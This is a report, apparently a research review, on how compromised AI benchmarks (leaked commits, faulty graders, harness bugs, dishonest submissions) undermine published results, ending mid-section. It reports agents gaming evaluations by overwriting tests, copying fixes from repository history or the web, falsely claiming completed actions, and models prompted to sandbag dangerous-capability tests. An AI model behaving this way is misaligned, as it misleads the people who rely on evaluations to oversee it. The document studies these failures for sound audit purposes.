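# How far a compromised AI evaluation or benchmark undermines the results drawn from it

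## What an evaluation pipeline is and how it can be compromised

An AI evaluation is a test whose result people use as evidence of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Different developers can run the same benchmark and compare their models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

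A benchmark consists of data, software and human judgement, and any of these can fail. Questions leak into training data, answer keys contain mistakes, grading programs skip cases, and people sometimes cheat. Researchers often discover these faults only after the scores have appeared in papers and on leaderboards, and must then work out which published results still hold. In this report, "compromise" means any leak, fault or tampering, accidental or deliberate, in a part of an evaluation that can make its results mean something different from what readers think they mean.

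### From one task to a claim about a model

TAU-bench Airline, for example, is a customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks. In each task, a second language model plays a customer who makes a request about a flight reservation, and the system under test must carry out or refuse the request according to the airline's policy. A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators put it inside a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control loop that turns the model into an agent. Separate software, called the harness, presents the task, carries out the agent's actions and collects its answers. The actions change an environment, which in this benchmark is a copy of the airline's database. The harness stores a record of the whole run, called a trajectory.

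A grader, which may be code, a person or another model, then passes or fails the run. TAU-bench uses code that compares the final database with the one a correct solution would leave behind. Engineering guidance from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example of why the database matters more than the conversation: an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

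The average of the passes becomes a score. The score fills a row on a leaderboard and may feed a composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Somebody then makes a claim, for instance that one model is better than another at customer service. The evaluation's pipeline is every step between the model and the published result. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, warn against reading a score as a direct observation of ability, because each stage of the pipeline can distort the score.

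### What goes wrong at each stage

An evaluation's test items can be compromised if the questions or answers were in the model's training data, or if the model can find them during the test. Its score then partly reflects access to the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Eriksson and colleagues recount a 2023 check by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who gave GPT-4 easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It regularly solved those posted before 5 September 2021 but none of those posted later.

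Answer keys can also be wrong. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an error in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. The instruction for one task names one data file, but the reference solution reads another. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch.

Errors also commonly arise in the connection between the test items and the model. Evaluators often reach a model through a company that hosts it, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes hosts that returned rate-limit errors, empty replies or answers cut off halfway. If the harness marks these as wrong answers, the model's score drops because of the host's failures. The way submissions are packaged can also lower scores. In *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can predict their own running time, 14 of 47 submissions first scored 0 because a Python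 tool refuses files dated before 1980. The researchers changed the dates and graded the submissions again.

A scaffold can contain answers to the benchmark it is used on. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public leaderboard that runs many models through one harness. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports that HAL withdrew the results of a scaffold called Few-Shot after its maintainers found benchmark tasks among the worked examples in the prompt.

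An evaluation environment can contain ways to pass that its designers did not plan. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications, and it counts one attack as successful if the application contacts a forbidden server. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, noticed that agents passed this check with suspicious consistency. The agents could contact the server themselves because it was on the same internal network, and blocking that access lowered success rates by 10%. In coding benchmarks, the unplanned way to pass may be a repository history that still contains the fix, as The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported in the case of the model IQuest-Coder.

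A benchmark's environment can also degrade after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) points out that tasks relying on outside packages, programming interfaces or websites can break with no change in any agent's ability. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, which lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 points.

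Graders sometimes reject correct work as well as accept incorrect work. Another ScienceAgentBench task requires drugs to be given in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but its checker searches for the name "Foscarnet", so an answer in the requested format fails. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks to see how often they were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the work, and in 7 more the task was broken. These 23 cases make up 15.3% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. The audit covered only failures, so it gives no estimate of how many recorded passes were undeserved.

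Agents sometimes pass tests they should have failed. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a software-engineering benchmark, without solving anything, by overwriting the test files with a trivial test.

When a model serves as judge, its biases can affect the score. Zhu and colleagues also report that the judge in WebArena, a test of web navigation, accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A". Code is not necessarily a safer grader. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, compared a model judge with code-based checkers and had a person label a sample of runs. The person agreed with the judge on 34 of the 36 runs that only the judge had passed, and with the checkers on 19 of the 24 runs that only the checkers had passed. Most disagreements between the judge and the checkers arose because one of them was too strict.

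The grader may also never run. TAU-bench grades an episode only when it formally ends, which requires the agent to call a terminating tool, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or the simulated customer to reply with a stop signal. HAL ran the same models under Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for this benchmark, and under its own general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist. The Generalist quit after sending the customer one closing message. Unless it had already transferred the customer, the grader usually didn't run, and the harness recorded the episode as a failure. Liu found that the grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

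The published results, pooled over nine models, put the Generalist 13 points behind on the 41 tasks whose solution queries or changes the database. That gap disappeared when Liu graded the missing episodes under the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent. A reader of the published results could easily have concluded that a general-purpose agent is much less accurate.

Mistakes can also enter after grading. HAL's cost column counted some model calls twice, so the token count was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. Its stored trajectories also included actions by the grader, which replays the correct solution through the same environment. In 58 records the agent had used no tools, yet the file shows the complete correct sequence of actions. Such errors carry over into any study of those files and any index that copies a score.

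Finally, the tester may be dishonest. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, accepts results from companies that run their own agents. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that one company, OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions inside its agent's program file. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and the company apologised publicly. A developer might also want a low score, so that its model avoids safety regulation. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally elsewhere.

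### Part, intent and reach

The consequences of a compromise depend mostly on which part of the pipeline failed, whether the failure was deliberate, and how many results rely on that part.

| Fault | Part | Accident or intent | Results that share the part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and answer key use different files | Item and answer key | Accident | Every agent's result on 1 of 102 tasks | Tu and colleagues |
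| Websites changed after release | Environment | Accident | Later results on 13 of 46 Chrome tasks | Zhu and colleagues |
| Agent can overwrite the tests | Environment and grader | Accident in the design | Every result on every task | Zhu and colleagues |
| Grader does not run | Harness and grader | Accident | About half of one scaffold's episodes | Liu |
| Encrypted solutions in the agent | Scaffold | Intent, to all appearances | One company's submission | Terminal-Bench |

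Intent is the hardest of the three to establish. QuantFlow, another company on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, uploaded the folder of tests along with its agent and said the folder was left over from its internal code. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit. Whether the explanation is true matters a great deal for how far one should trust the company's other results, but not for this score, since the agent had the tests either way.

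Some cases fit neither label well. An agent called ForgeCode repeatedly fetched solutions from the internet and put them into its own instruction file. The benchmark's designers had allowed internet access for honest reasons, and the agent exploited it. Terminal-Bench rescored those runs to 0.

A bad item can affect less of a benchmark score than bad grading code can, because the same code may grade many items. In a benchmark of N equally weighted items, a fault in one item can move a score by at most 1/N, which is 2 percentage points on TAU-bench Airline and 0.2 on a benchmark of 500 items. Every model tested was given the same bad item, and anyone with the stored per-item results can drop it and recompute the average.

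Defective test items can together shift a benchmark's scores. An audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 reported in *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of 89 tasks, and after repairs the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. The agents' order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new rankings (1 would mean an identical order).

Grading code has no such limit. Liu describes a command in τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, that regrades old trajectories with new code. The command recognised one type of recording by matching a single agent name. Four files had a slightly different agent name, so the command rebuilt their environment without the tools that the simulated user needed, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command issued warnings but raised no error, and it produced an ordinary-looking score.

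Shared code can also affect the systems being tested unequally. Both HAL scaffolds faced the same rule about when an episode ends, but it hurt only one of them. Each task was sound, so reading the tasks one at a time would not have revealed the problem, and Liu had to recompute the scores from the raw logs. In practice, faults also seem to divide fairly sharply into narrow and sweeping ones. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an automated audit of agent benchmarks, found that most flaws affect either a single task or all of them.

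### Sampling noise and poor validity

Chance can make a score misleading even when every part of the pipeline works. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, has only 198 questions. Epoch AI ran one model on it with several prompts and settings and got average scores from 74% to 80%. By the standard formula, a score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a six-point gap is unremarkable. Epoch AI also saw similar variation when it didn't change the settings.

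The effective number of questions may be smaller still. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* observes that when questions vary widely in difficulty, only a few of them help measure any given level of ability.

More items or more runs reduce this kind of noise, but they don't correct a compromise. A hundred more runs of the Generalist under the same harness would only have measured the wrong score more precisely. If the harness records each server error as a failure, the errors shift the score in only one direction and count as a compromise, though they are easy to mistake for noise because they come and go. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that shared caches and exhausted resources make runs depend on one another, which makes the standard error wrong as well.

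The other reason is that a test can work perfectly and still measure the wrong thing, which researchers call poor construct validity. Eriksson and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar-exam questions. Even if the questions were secret, the answer key was correct and the grader made no mistakes, a high score on the bar exam would be weak evidence that a model can practise law.

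A compromised evaluation is not always easy to distinguish from one with poor validity. TAU-bench Airline includes deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed under the airline's rules, and on these it passes any agent that leaves the database alone. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the benchmark's tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o does. It seems better to count this as a compromise, because a stricter grading rule would fix it without changing what the benchmark is for. One could also call it poor validity, since the grader applies its existing rule correctly.

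The same weakness affects Liu's correction of the HAL scores. Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, where an untouched database passes. On tasks that do require a change, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33.

### The questions a compromise leaves open

Finding a fault in an evaluation does little to establish whether its published results still hold. The auditors of *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, review any run with a leak or an attempt at cheating, but they mark the score untrustworthy only if the behaviour changed the verdict. For any compromise, a reader needs to know which results the faulty part affected, by how much, and which claims change as a consequence.

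In the HAL case, about half of the Generalist's episodes had not been graded. Grading them raised its pooled accuracy on the 41 tasks from 0.30 to 0.43. The results no longer support the claim that a general-purpose agent is much less accurate on this benchmark. The Generalist still trails Tool-Calling on seven of the nine models, down from eight, though several of those gaps are too small to distinguish from chance with this data.

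## Exposed, altered or overturned: three claims about a result

When people learn that an evaluation or benchmark was compromised, they usually ask whether the published results are still valid. That question combines three claims that need different evidence.

A result is exposed if the compromised part helped to produce it. This depends only on how the evaluation was run, so it can often be checked from version numbers and dates. A result is altered if it differs from what the same model would have scored had that part not been compromised. A conclusion is overturned if it no longer holds once the altered results are corrected.

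A flaw in an evaluation can overturn a conclusion only if it altered the result, and it can alter only results that were exposed to it. But an exposed result may be unaltered, and an altered result may still support the conclusion. In the HAL case, all of the Generalist's episodes were exposed, but many of the ungraded ones were real failures, and grading them did not change their scores. The Generalist's overall scores did change, which overturned the claim of a large gap but not the claim that it trails on most models.

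It is hard to establish that a fault altered a result, because that means comparing the result with what would have happened without the fault. HAL's fault came after the agents had finished working, so Liu could get the correct verdicts by grading the stored episodes. But a leaked answer changes what the agent does, so the stored record can't show what the agent would have done without it. A new run on a repaired test may also come out differently by chance alone. One can usually estimate how far a leak moved an average score, but can rarely tell whether a particular pass was undeserved.

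### Why "invalid" does not mean "false"

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original evidence supports the belief. In his standard example, an object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red, but then we learn that red lights are shining on it. The object may well be red, since red things also look red under red light, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

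A compromise is normally an undercutting defeater. If a model passes 80% of a coding test whose environment contained the answers, it may still be able to solve 80% of the tasks without them, but the score is no longer a good reason to believe so. If the same model then scores 60% on a repaired version, the new score is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the model can't solve 80% of the tasks.

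Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack a certain skill, and that on a sound test it passes 90% of the time with the skill and 10% without it. A pass then raises the probability that it has the skill from 50% to 90%. Now suppose the answers have leaked, and a model that would otherwise fail finds them 30% of the time. A skilled model then passes 93% of the time and an unskilled one 37%, so a pass raises the probability only to about 72%. If models always find the answers, every model passes and the probability stays at 50%. The leak can reduce or eliminate the increase from a pass, but it can't push the probability below 50%.

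This limit applies to evidence that a leak exists. Evidence that a model used the leak can be more damaging. If weak models look up answers more often than strong ones, a logged lookup is some evidence that the model lacks the skill, so it also partly rebuts the claim. However, audits of coding benchmarks suggest that strong models, too, look up answers they don't need.

It also matters whether a fault raises or lowers scores. Answers left in the environment can raise a score but hardly ever lower it, so such a leak gives little reason to doubt a finding that a model did badly.

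Suppose an exam candidate turns out, after the exam, to have had the answer key in a sealed envelope. The discovery undercuts the mark, because a high mark from someone with the answers is poor evidence of knowledge. Then the invigilator finds the seal intact. The candidate can't have used the key, so the mark was exposed but not altered, and it is as good evidence as it was before anyone found the envelope.

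The exam board may still annul the mark, either to deter other candidates or because it doubts that it can tell a broken seal from an intact one. These can be good reasons, but neither implies that the candidate doesn't know the subject.

An AI agent's trajectory can show whether the agent accessed leaked answers. If none of the recorded commands touched them, the leak probably made no difference to the result. If nobody kept the trajectory, that evidence is lost.

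### The leaked commits

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks in which agents repair real bugs in public software projects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in Python, SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 in other programming languages, and SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks that require larger changes. The projects use Git, a program that stores each saved change as a "commit". To build a task, the designers set a project back to the commit before the repair, and the agent must fix the bug so that a set of tests passes. Setting the files back does not delete the later commits, so unless the designers also remove those, the repair is still on the disk. An agent can then find it by searching the commit messages and displaying the right commit.

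In September 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified reported that agents were looking at later commits in the repositories. Members of the SWE-bench team replied that this was an ordinary bug in which their code for hiding those commits had proved insufficient. They said it affected a tiny fraction of runs by a tiny fraction of agents, that only recent models seemed to exploit it, and that the overall trends stood. They also issued repaired environments. A critic pointed out that the team had described its own check as a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check existing trajectories. The team had good evidence that the flaw existed but little evidence of how many results it had altered.

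About two months later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the team's reply some support. CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating, and people then checked the successful cases. The logs covered 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with one attempt per model. Anthropic's Opus 4 sometimes viewed later commits, but CAISI found no case in which it viewed the fix for the bug it was working on. As far as CAISI could tell, the leaked commits exposed these results but did not alter them.

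CAISI published an example in which Opus 4 searched the version history for a string related to the tests and found a later commit that changed the test logic for the same issue. An agent that knows what the tests will check has an advantage even if it never sees the fix. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed cases. In the same logs, OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks after fetching newer code from the internet. Removing the later commits would not have prevented this.

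IQuest-Coder's score is a clearer case of alteration. Its developer, IQuestLab, first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reported that IQuestLab had published the model's trajectories and that a developer known as Xeophon noticed later commits in the environment. According to AiCybr's technical review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used outdated copies of the environment, and a new evaluation in the official one gave 76.2%.

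IQuest-Coder's score fell from 81.4% to 76.2%, a difference of 26 of the 500 tasks. At 81.4%, it was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) and GPT-5.1 (76.3%). At 76.2%, it is slightly behind both, so the claim that it led them is overturned. The claim that this 40-billion-parameter model beats the far larger Kimi K2 (69.2%) still holds.

### Looking up an answer and needing it

Cursor, which sells a coding editor and its own model, Composer, published a much larger audit in 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an agent that Cursor built to read 731 trajectories of Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The agent did not see whether a run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Cursor then ran the benchmark again in a stricter harness, which replaced the project's history with a single commit and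 blocked the internet except for approved package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Opus 4.8 seems able to solve by itself roughly three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up, so the 63% is not the share of its score that was undeserved. Its score of 87.1% on 731 tasks is about 637 passes, and the auditor classed about 401 of those as retrieved. If the model could have solved none of those 401 tasks by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell to 73%, or about 534 passes.

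That estimate assumes the other runs would have kept their verdicts. The stricter harness may have blocked legitimate uses of the web, which would make the fall too large. It also can't remove what a model remembers from training, which would make the fall too small. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the repair or details of the problem statement for some tasks. Even so, copying appears to be a poor sign of inability here. A log that shows Opus 4.8 copying a repair mostly undercuts the pass, but it gives little reason to think the model couldn't have solved the task itself.

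The leaked commits were the smaller part of the problem. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web in 57% of the trajectories and searched the project's history for it in only 9%. The 14.1-point drop combines both routes, so it isn't the effect of the leaked commits alone.

Cursor is a vendor with an interest in the outcome of its study. It competes with some of the developers whose models it tested, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. However, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Jain also gives no error rate for the auditing agent.

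Two other groups measured the effect of the leaked commits without closing off the web. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division, 2026) compared the public environments of SWE-Bench Pro with cleaned copies and found that the leak raised scores by up to 6.9% for the affected models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) made the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual with eight models in one scaffold. After the cleanup, the score of Opus 4.7 fell by 8 points, that of Kimi 2.6 by 5 and that of Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.

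Each of those falls comes from a single run per setting, and a 2-point fall on 300 tasks is only six tasks, a difference chance could easily produce. But none of the eight models scored higher after the cleanup. If the leak had made no difference, some scores should have risen.

The size of an alteration is a poor guide to whether it overturns a result. In the benchmark Commit0, agents must rewrite code that was removed from a software project, but the designers had left the original code in the project's version history. *Hodoscope* (2026) reports that after this was fixed, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50% to 18.8%, MiniMax-M2.1 from 25% to 12.5%, and GPT-5.2-Codex from 62.5% to 50%. These scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a set of 16 tasks, so GPT-5.2-Codex would have solved only two fewer tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 lost more than half its score, but the order of the three models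 stayed the same.

Among the 18 configurations in Jain's results for SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 at its highest setting lost the most, 9.1 points, but remained first. Composer 2.5 lost 7.5 points and dropped from ninth place to last.

| Model | Benchmark | Score before repair | Score after repair | Routes closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder | SWE-bench Verified | 81.4% | 76.2% | Later commits | AiCybr |
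| Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | Later commits and web | Jain |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | Later commits and web | Jain |
| Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | Later commits and web | Jain |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | Later commits and web | Jain |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Commit0 | 50.0% | 18.8% | Later commits | *Hodoscope* |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Commit0 | 62.5% | 50.0% | Later commits | *Hodoscope* |

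### One flaw, different reach

Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Cursor's stricter harness on both SWE-Bench Pro and Multilingual. Jain concludes that newer models cheat far more than older ones. Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, counted lookups instead of score changes and got a different result. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve's audit marked more than 12% of the reviewed SWE-Bench Pro runs as cheating for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, while most models ignored the leak.

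A summary of a Datacurve talk from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) puts the rate of attempts to recover a repair from the history at 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7 and about 1% for Google's Gemini models, with no attempts observed for OpenAI's GPT models. According to the summary, these attempts may not have succeeded, and the talk gave no exact denominators.

So Opus 4.6 seems to have looked for answers often without its score depending on them. Differences in prompts and scaffolds may explain part of the discrepancy. But Jain's inference is weak in any case. A small fall in score doesn't show that a model rarely looks, because the score would also fall only slightly if the model looked often but could have solved those tasks anyway.

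The same model can react differently in different setups. Opus 4.7 lost 8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual in the *Claw-SWE-Bench* comparison, which blocked access only to the later commits. In Cursor's harness, which also blocked access to the web, it lost between 1.6 and 5.1 points, depending on its effort setting. Jain notes that attempts to cheat became more frequent when the model was prompted to keep working without stopping.

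A flaw's effect on scores can also change within days as a model trains. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a model in training at Poolside, an AI developer. Over one weekend, its score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and they traced the increase to the leaked commits. The flaw had been in the environment from the start, but the model had only just learned to exploit it.

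The date of a repair doesn't reliably separate exposed results from sound ones either. SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later commits from their environments and did further cleanup in early 2026, but Cursor was still using older copies. The code that built the environments for *Claw-SWE-Bench* cleaned the Python projects but not the others. Adams and colleagues found the same flaw in Multi-SWE-bench. They also found that SWE-PolyBench's published environments were clean, but that building new ones from the benchmark's code would bring the leak back.

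The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center hid the history in its own runs, and warns that the official copies in a public registry may still be unpatched. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that deletes all history after the original bug report and blocks network access. Scores from that setup were not exposed to this leak, but other scores reported under the same benchmark name were.

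### Two default rules

People who have to decide what to do with exposed results tend towards one of two opposite rules. The stricter rule is to discard every exposed result. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. A result is evidence only if there is good reason to think the evaluation worked as intended.
2. A compromise removes that reason for every exposed result.
3. Nobody can reliably tell afterwards which exposed results the compromise altered.
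4. Relying on a bad result does more harm than doing without it.
5. Therefore one should discard every exposed result.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) applies a similar rule to single runs. Its evaluators forbid the Git commands "git log" and "git show", which display a project's history. Where they can't disable these commands for an agent, they search the trajectory afterwards and count a successful run as a failure if it contains either command.

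The best objection is to the second premise. How much exposure weakens a result depends on how often agents used the flaw, and the effect can be small. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes an audit by Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents and tests agents on ten past changes to its own software. Agents could reach the solutions in all 339 audited runs. They ran Git commands in every run, most commonly "git log", but retrieved the solution in only 49. In 32 of those runs they copied it, and in the other 17 they read it and relied on it.

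The discard rule would also throw away the other 290 runs. A search for "git log" would do little better, since programmers use that command for ordinary reasons, such as finding out when a function changed. Evaluators can reasonably penalise the command if they forbade it beforehand, but its presence in a log is weak evidence that the agent copied anything.

The word "discard" in the rule is also ambiguous. Counting the passes in which Opus 4.8 retrieved the repair as failures gives it a score of about 32% on SWE-Bench Pro. Deleting every run in which it retrieved the repair, whether or not the run passed, gives it at least about 75% on the remaining tasks. Those tasks may also be easier than average, because an agent has less reason to look up what it can already do. Cursor's new run gave a score of 73%.

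The more lenient rule is to keep every result that nobody has shown to be altered. Its defenders can argue:

1. A published result had support when it appeared.
2. One may go on relying on a supported result until there is evidence that it is wrong.
3. Exposure is not evidence that a result is wrong.
4. Therefore one may keep an exposed result until somebody shows that the compromise altered it.

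Here too, the second premise is the weak one. The third is roughly right, as Pollock's distinction explains, but evidence can stop supporting a belief without anyone showing that the belief is wrong. Someone who learns about the red lights can't keep insisting that the object is red until a critic proves otherwise.

The lenient rule also rewards people for not checking. Superconductor's top-ranked agent was Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting, running in Cursor's editor. Until the company read the logs, nobody had shown that any result was altered, so Grok 4.5 would have stayed in first place under the rule. Seven of its runs had retrieved the solution. After Superconductor excluded the contaminated runs and reran them with the solutions out of reach, Grok 4.5 fell to eighth. Some of that drop may be chance, because there were only ten tasks.

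GPT-5.4 had no contaminated runs, and its own result was never altered. But the conclusion about its rank depended on other results that were altered, and it ended up sharing first place.

It seems best to call an exposed result doubtful, and to say how doubtful based on what audits of similar runs have found. Treating every exposed result as worthless seems wrong as a general policy, as does treating every unexamined result as sound.

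### The burden of proof

There is a good case that whoever published a doubtful result should have to resolve the doubt. They usually have the logs, can often run the model again, and benefit from the score. The users who reported the SWE-bench flaw in September 2025 had no practical way of checking every agent on the leaderboard.

The case for putting the burden of proof on the critic is that faults are common, as the audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 showed, and accusations are easy to make. If pointing to a defect were enough to suspend a result, companies could suspend their rivals' results at will.

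Splitting the burden of proof can meet both concerns. The critic should have to show that part of the evaluation was compromised and that an agent could use the fault to change a verdict. A single trajectory in which an agent retrieves the fix would be enough. The publisher should then have to show, from the logs or a new run, that the result still holds. By this standard, the users who reported the SWE-bench flaw had met their burden. The maintainers' assurance that it affected a tiny fraction of runs was inadequate at the time, because they had searched only briefly. CAISI later read its own logs and found evidence that made the assurance more plausible for the models of that time.

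An audit can also find cases that logs alone can't settle. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that, while working on a graphics task, found a small program on its author's website that solves a similar problem. The task's designers had taken inspiration from that program but had not copied it. Adapting a known solution to a related problem is normal in software engineering, so one could reasonably call this help legitimate. Until the evaluators say what help the test allows, there is no sound score to compare with the actual one, and so no basis for calling the actual score altered.

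Missing logs make the publisher's task harder, and sometimes impossible. There is still a strong argument for leaving the burden with the publisher, because returning it to the critic would give developers a reason to delete their logs or never publish them. IQuestLab published its trajectories, which outsiders could use to examine the fault. A developer that had published only the 81.4% score would have been much safer from correction.

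The opposing argument is that logs usually go missing for innocent reasons, such as storage costs, and that a missing log doesn't make it more likely that the agent copied an answer. Similarly, when a party in an American federal court loses electronic records, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to keep them from its opponent.

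These two arguments are compatible. If logs are missing, the publisher should be responsible for a new run, but the absence shouldn't change anyone's estimate of what happened unless the deletion looks deliberate. That estimate has to come from similar runs whose logs survive. If Opus 4.8 passed a SWE-Bench Pro task in an unlogged run with access to the web and later commits, Cursor's audit suggests that the model more likely than not retrieved the fix. There is little reason to suspect this of an unlogged pass by GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, because CAISI identified no successful lookup of newer code by GPT-5 in 498 attempts. If CAISI's tool missed nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/498, or 0.6%.

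Such estimates may not hold for a model's successors. Datacurve saw no GPT model search the history on SWE-Bench Pro, but versions of GPT-5.6 account for 16 of the 49 contaminated runs in Superconductor's audit. If no audit covers a similar model in a similar setup, the publisher has to rerun the model or accept that the score remains in doubt.

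## Tracing which results depend on the compromised part

Auditing the logs or rerunning the evaluation can show whether a compromise altered a particular result, but investigators first have to know which results to check. Scores from one benchmark appear in papers, leaderboards, composite indices and safety reports, and nobody can rerun them all.

Tracing the affected results takes three steps. The first is to determine the suspect period, which runs from the last check that showed the part to be sound until its confirmed repair. The second is to list the exposed results, meaning every result that used the part in that period. The third is to narrow the list to results that show evidence of having been altered by the fault. Mistakes in the early steps tend to be worse, because a result wrongly left off the list will never be examined, while one wrongly included takes someone an hour of reading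 logs.

### The suspect period

Suppose a laboratory's scale passes calibration on 1 March and reads 2% heavy at the next calibration on 1 September. Nobody knows when it began to drift, so the laboratory has to doubt every weighing since 1 March, even though the early ones may well have been accurate.

Under clause 7.10 of ISO/IEC 17025:2017, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, a laboratory that discovers faulty work must assess how significant it is, including its impact on earlier results, and where necessary tell its customers and recall the work. The clause sets no starting date for this review. When the fault is in an instrument, laboratories usually go back to its last good calibration, because that is when they last had evidence that it was accurate.

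Frequent calibration shortens the period for which a faulty instrument's measurements are in doubt. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that publishes benchmarks for computer hardware, requires in its 2026 rules for processor tests that energy measurements come from a power meter calibrated within the past year. If a meter fails its next yearly calibration, about a year of its measurements at most are in doubt.

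AI graders and test environments usually have no such schedule. The last good check may be the designers' review before release. If there was no review, the suspect period begins with the first use.

To shorten the suspect period, a check must also be able to catch the fault in question. Designers of coding tasks commonly confirm that the reference repair passes the tests, but this doesn't show whether an agent can find that repair in the project's history. Such a check would not have shortened the suspect period for the leaked commits in SWE-bench.

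Digital certificates raise a similar problem with dates. An authority issues a certificate to confirm that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, company or person. If somebody steals the key, the authority adds the certificate to a public list of revoked ones. RFC 5280, the 2008 internet standard for these lists, provides for two dates in each entry. The revocation date is when the authority processed the revocation. The optional invalidity date is when the authority knows or suspects the key became unsafe, which can be earlier. If a thief took a key in May and the authority revoked the certificate in July, a signature made in June is suspect, even though the certificate was not yet on the list.

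A notice about a faulty benchmark should give both the date the maintainers learned of the fault and the date it began to affect scores, because the first is a poor guide to the second.

A repair ends the suspect period only for people who use the repaired copy. Cursor, for example, did not use it. Where the records allow it, defining the period by version number is therefore safer than defining it by calendar date.

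### Leaked test data

Tracing contamination through training instead requires comparing each item's publication date with each model's training cutoff, the date its developer stopped collecting training data. An item published before a model's cutoff is exposed for that model, so the same benchmark can have a different set of exposed items for each model.

OpenAI released the benchmark EVMbench in February 2026 with Paradigm, an investment firm. The benchmark tests whether agents can detect, repair and exploit weaknesses in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells security audits of such contracts, examined the benchmark's 120 weaknesses, which came from 40 earlier audits, mostly public ones from 2024 and 2025.

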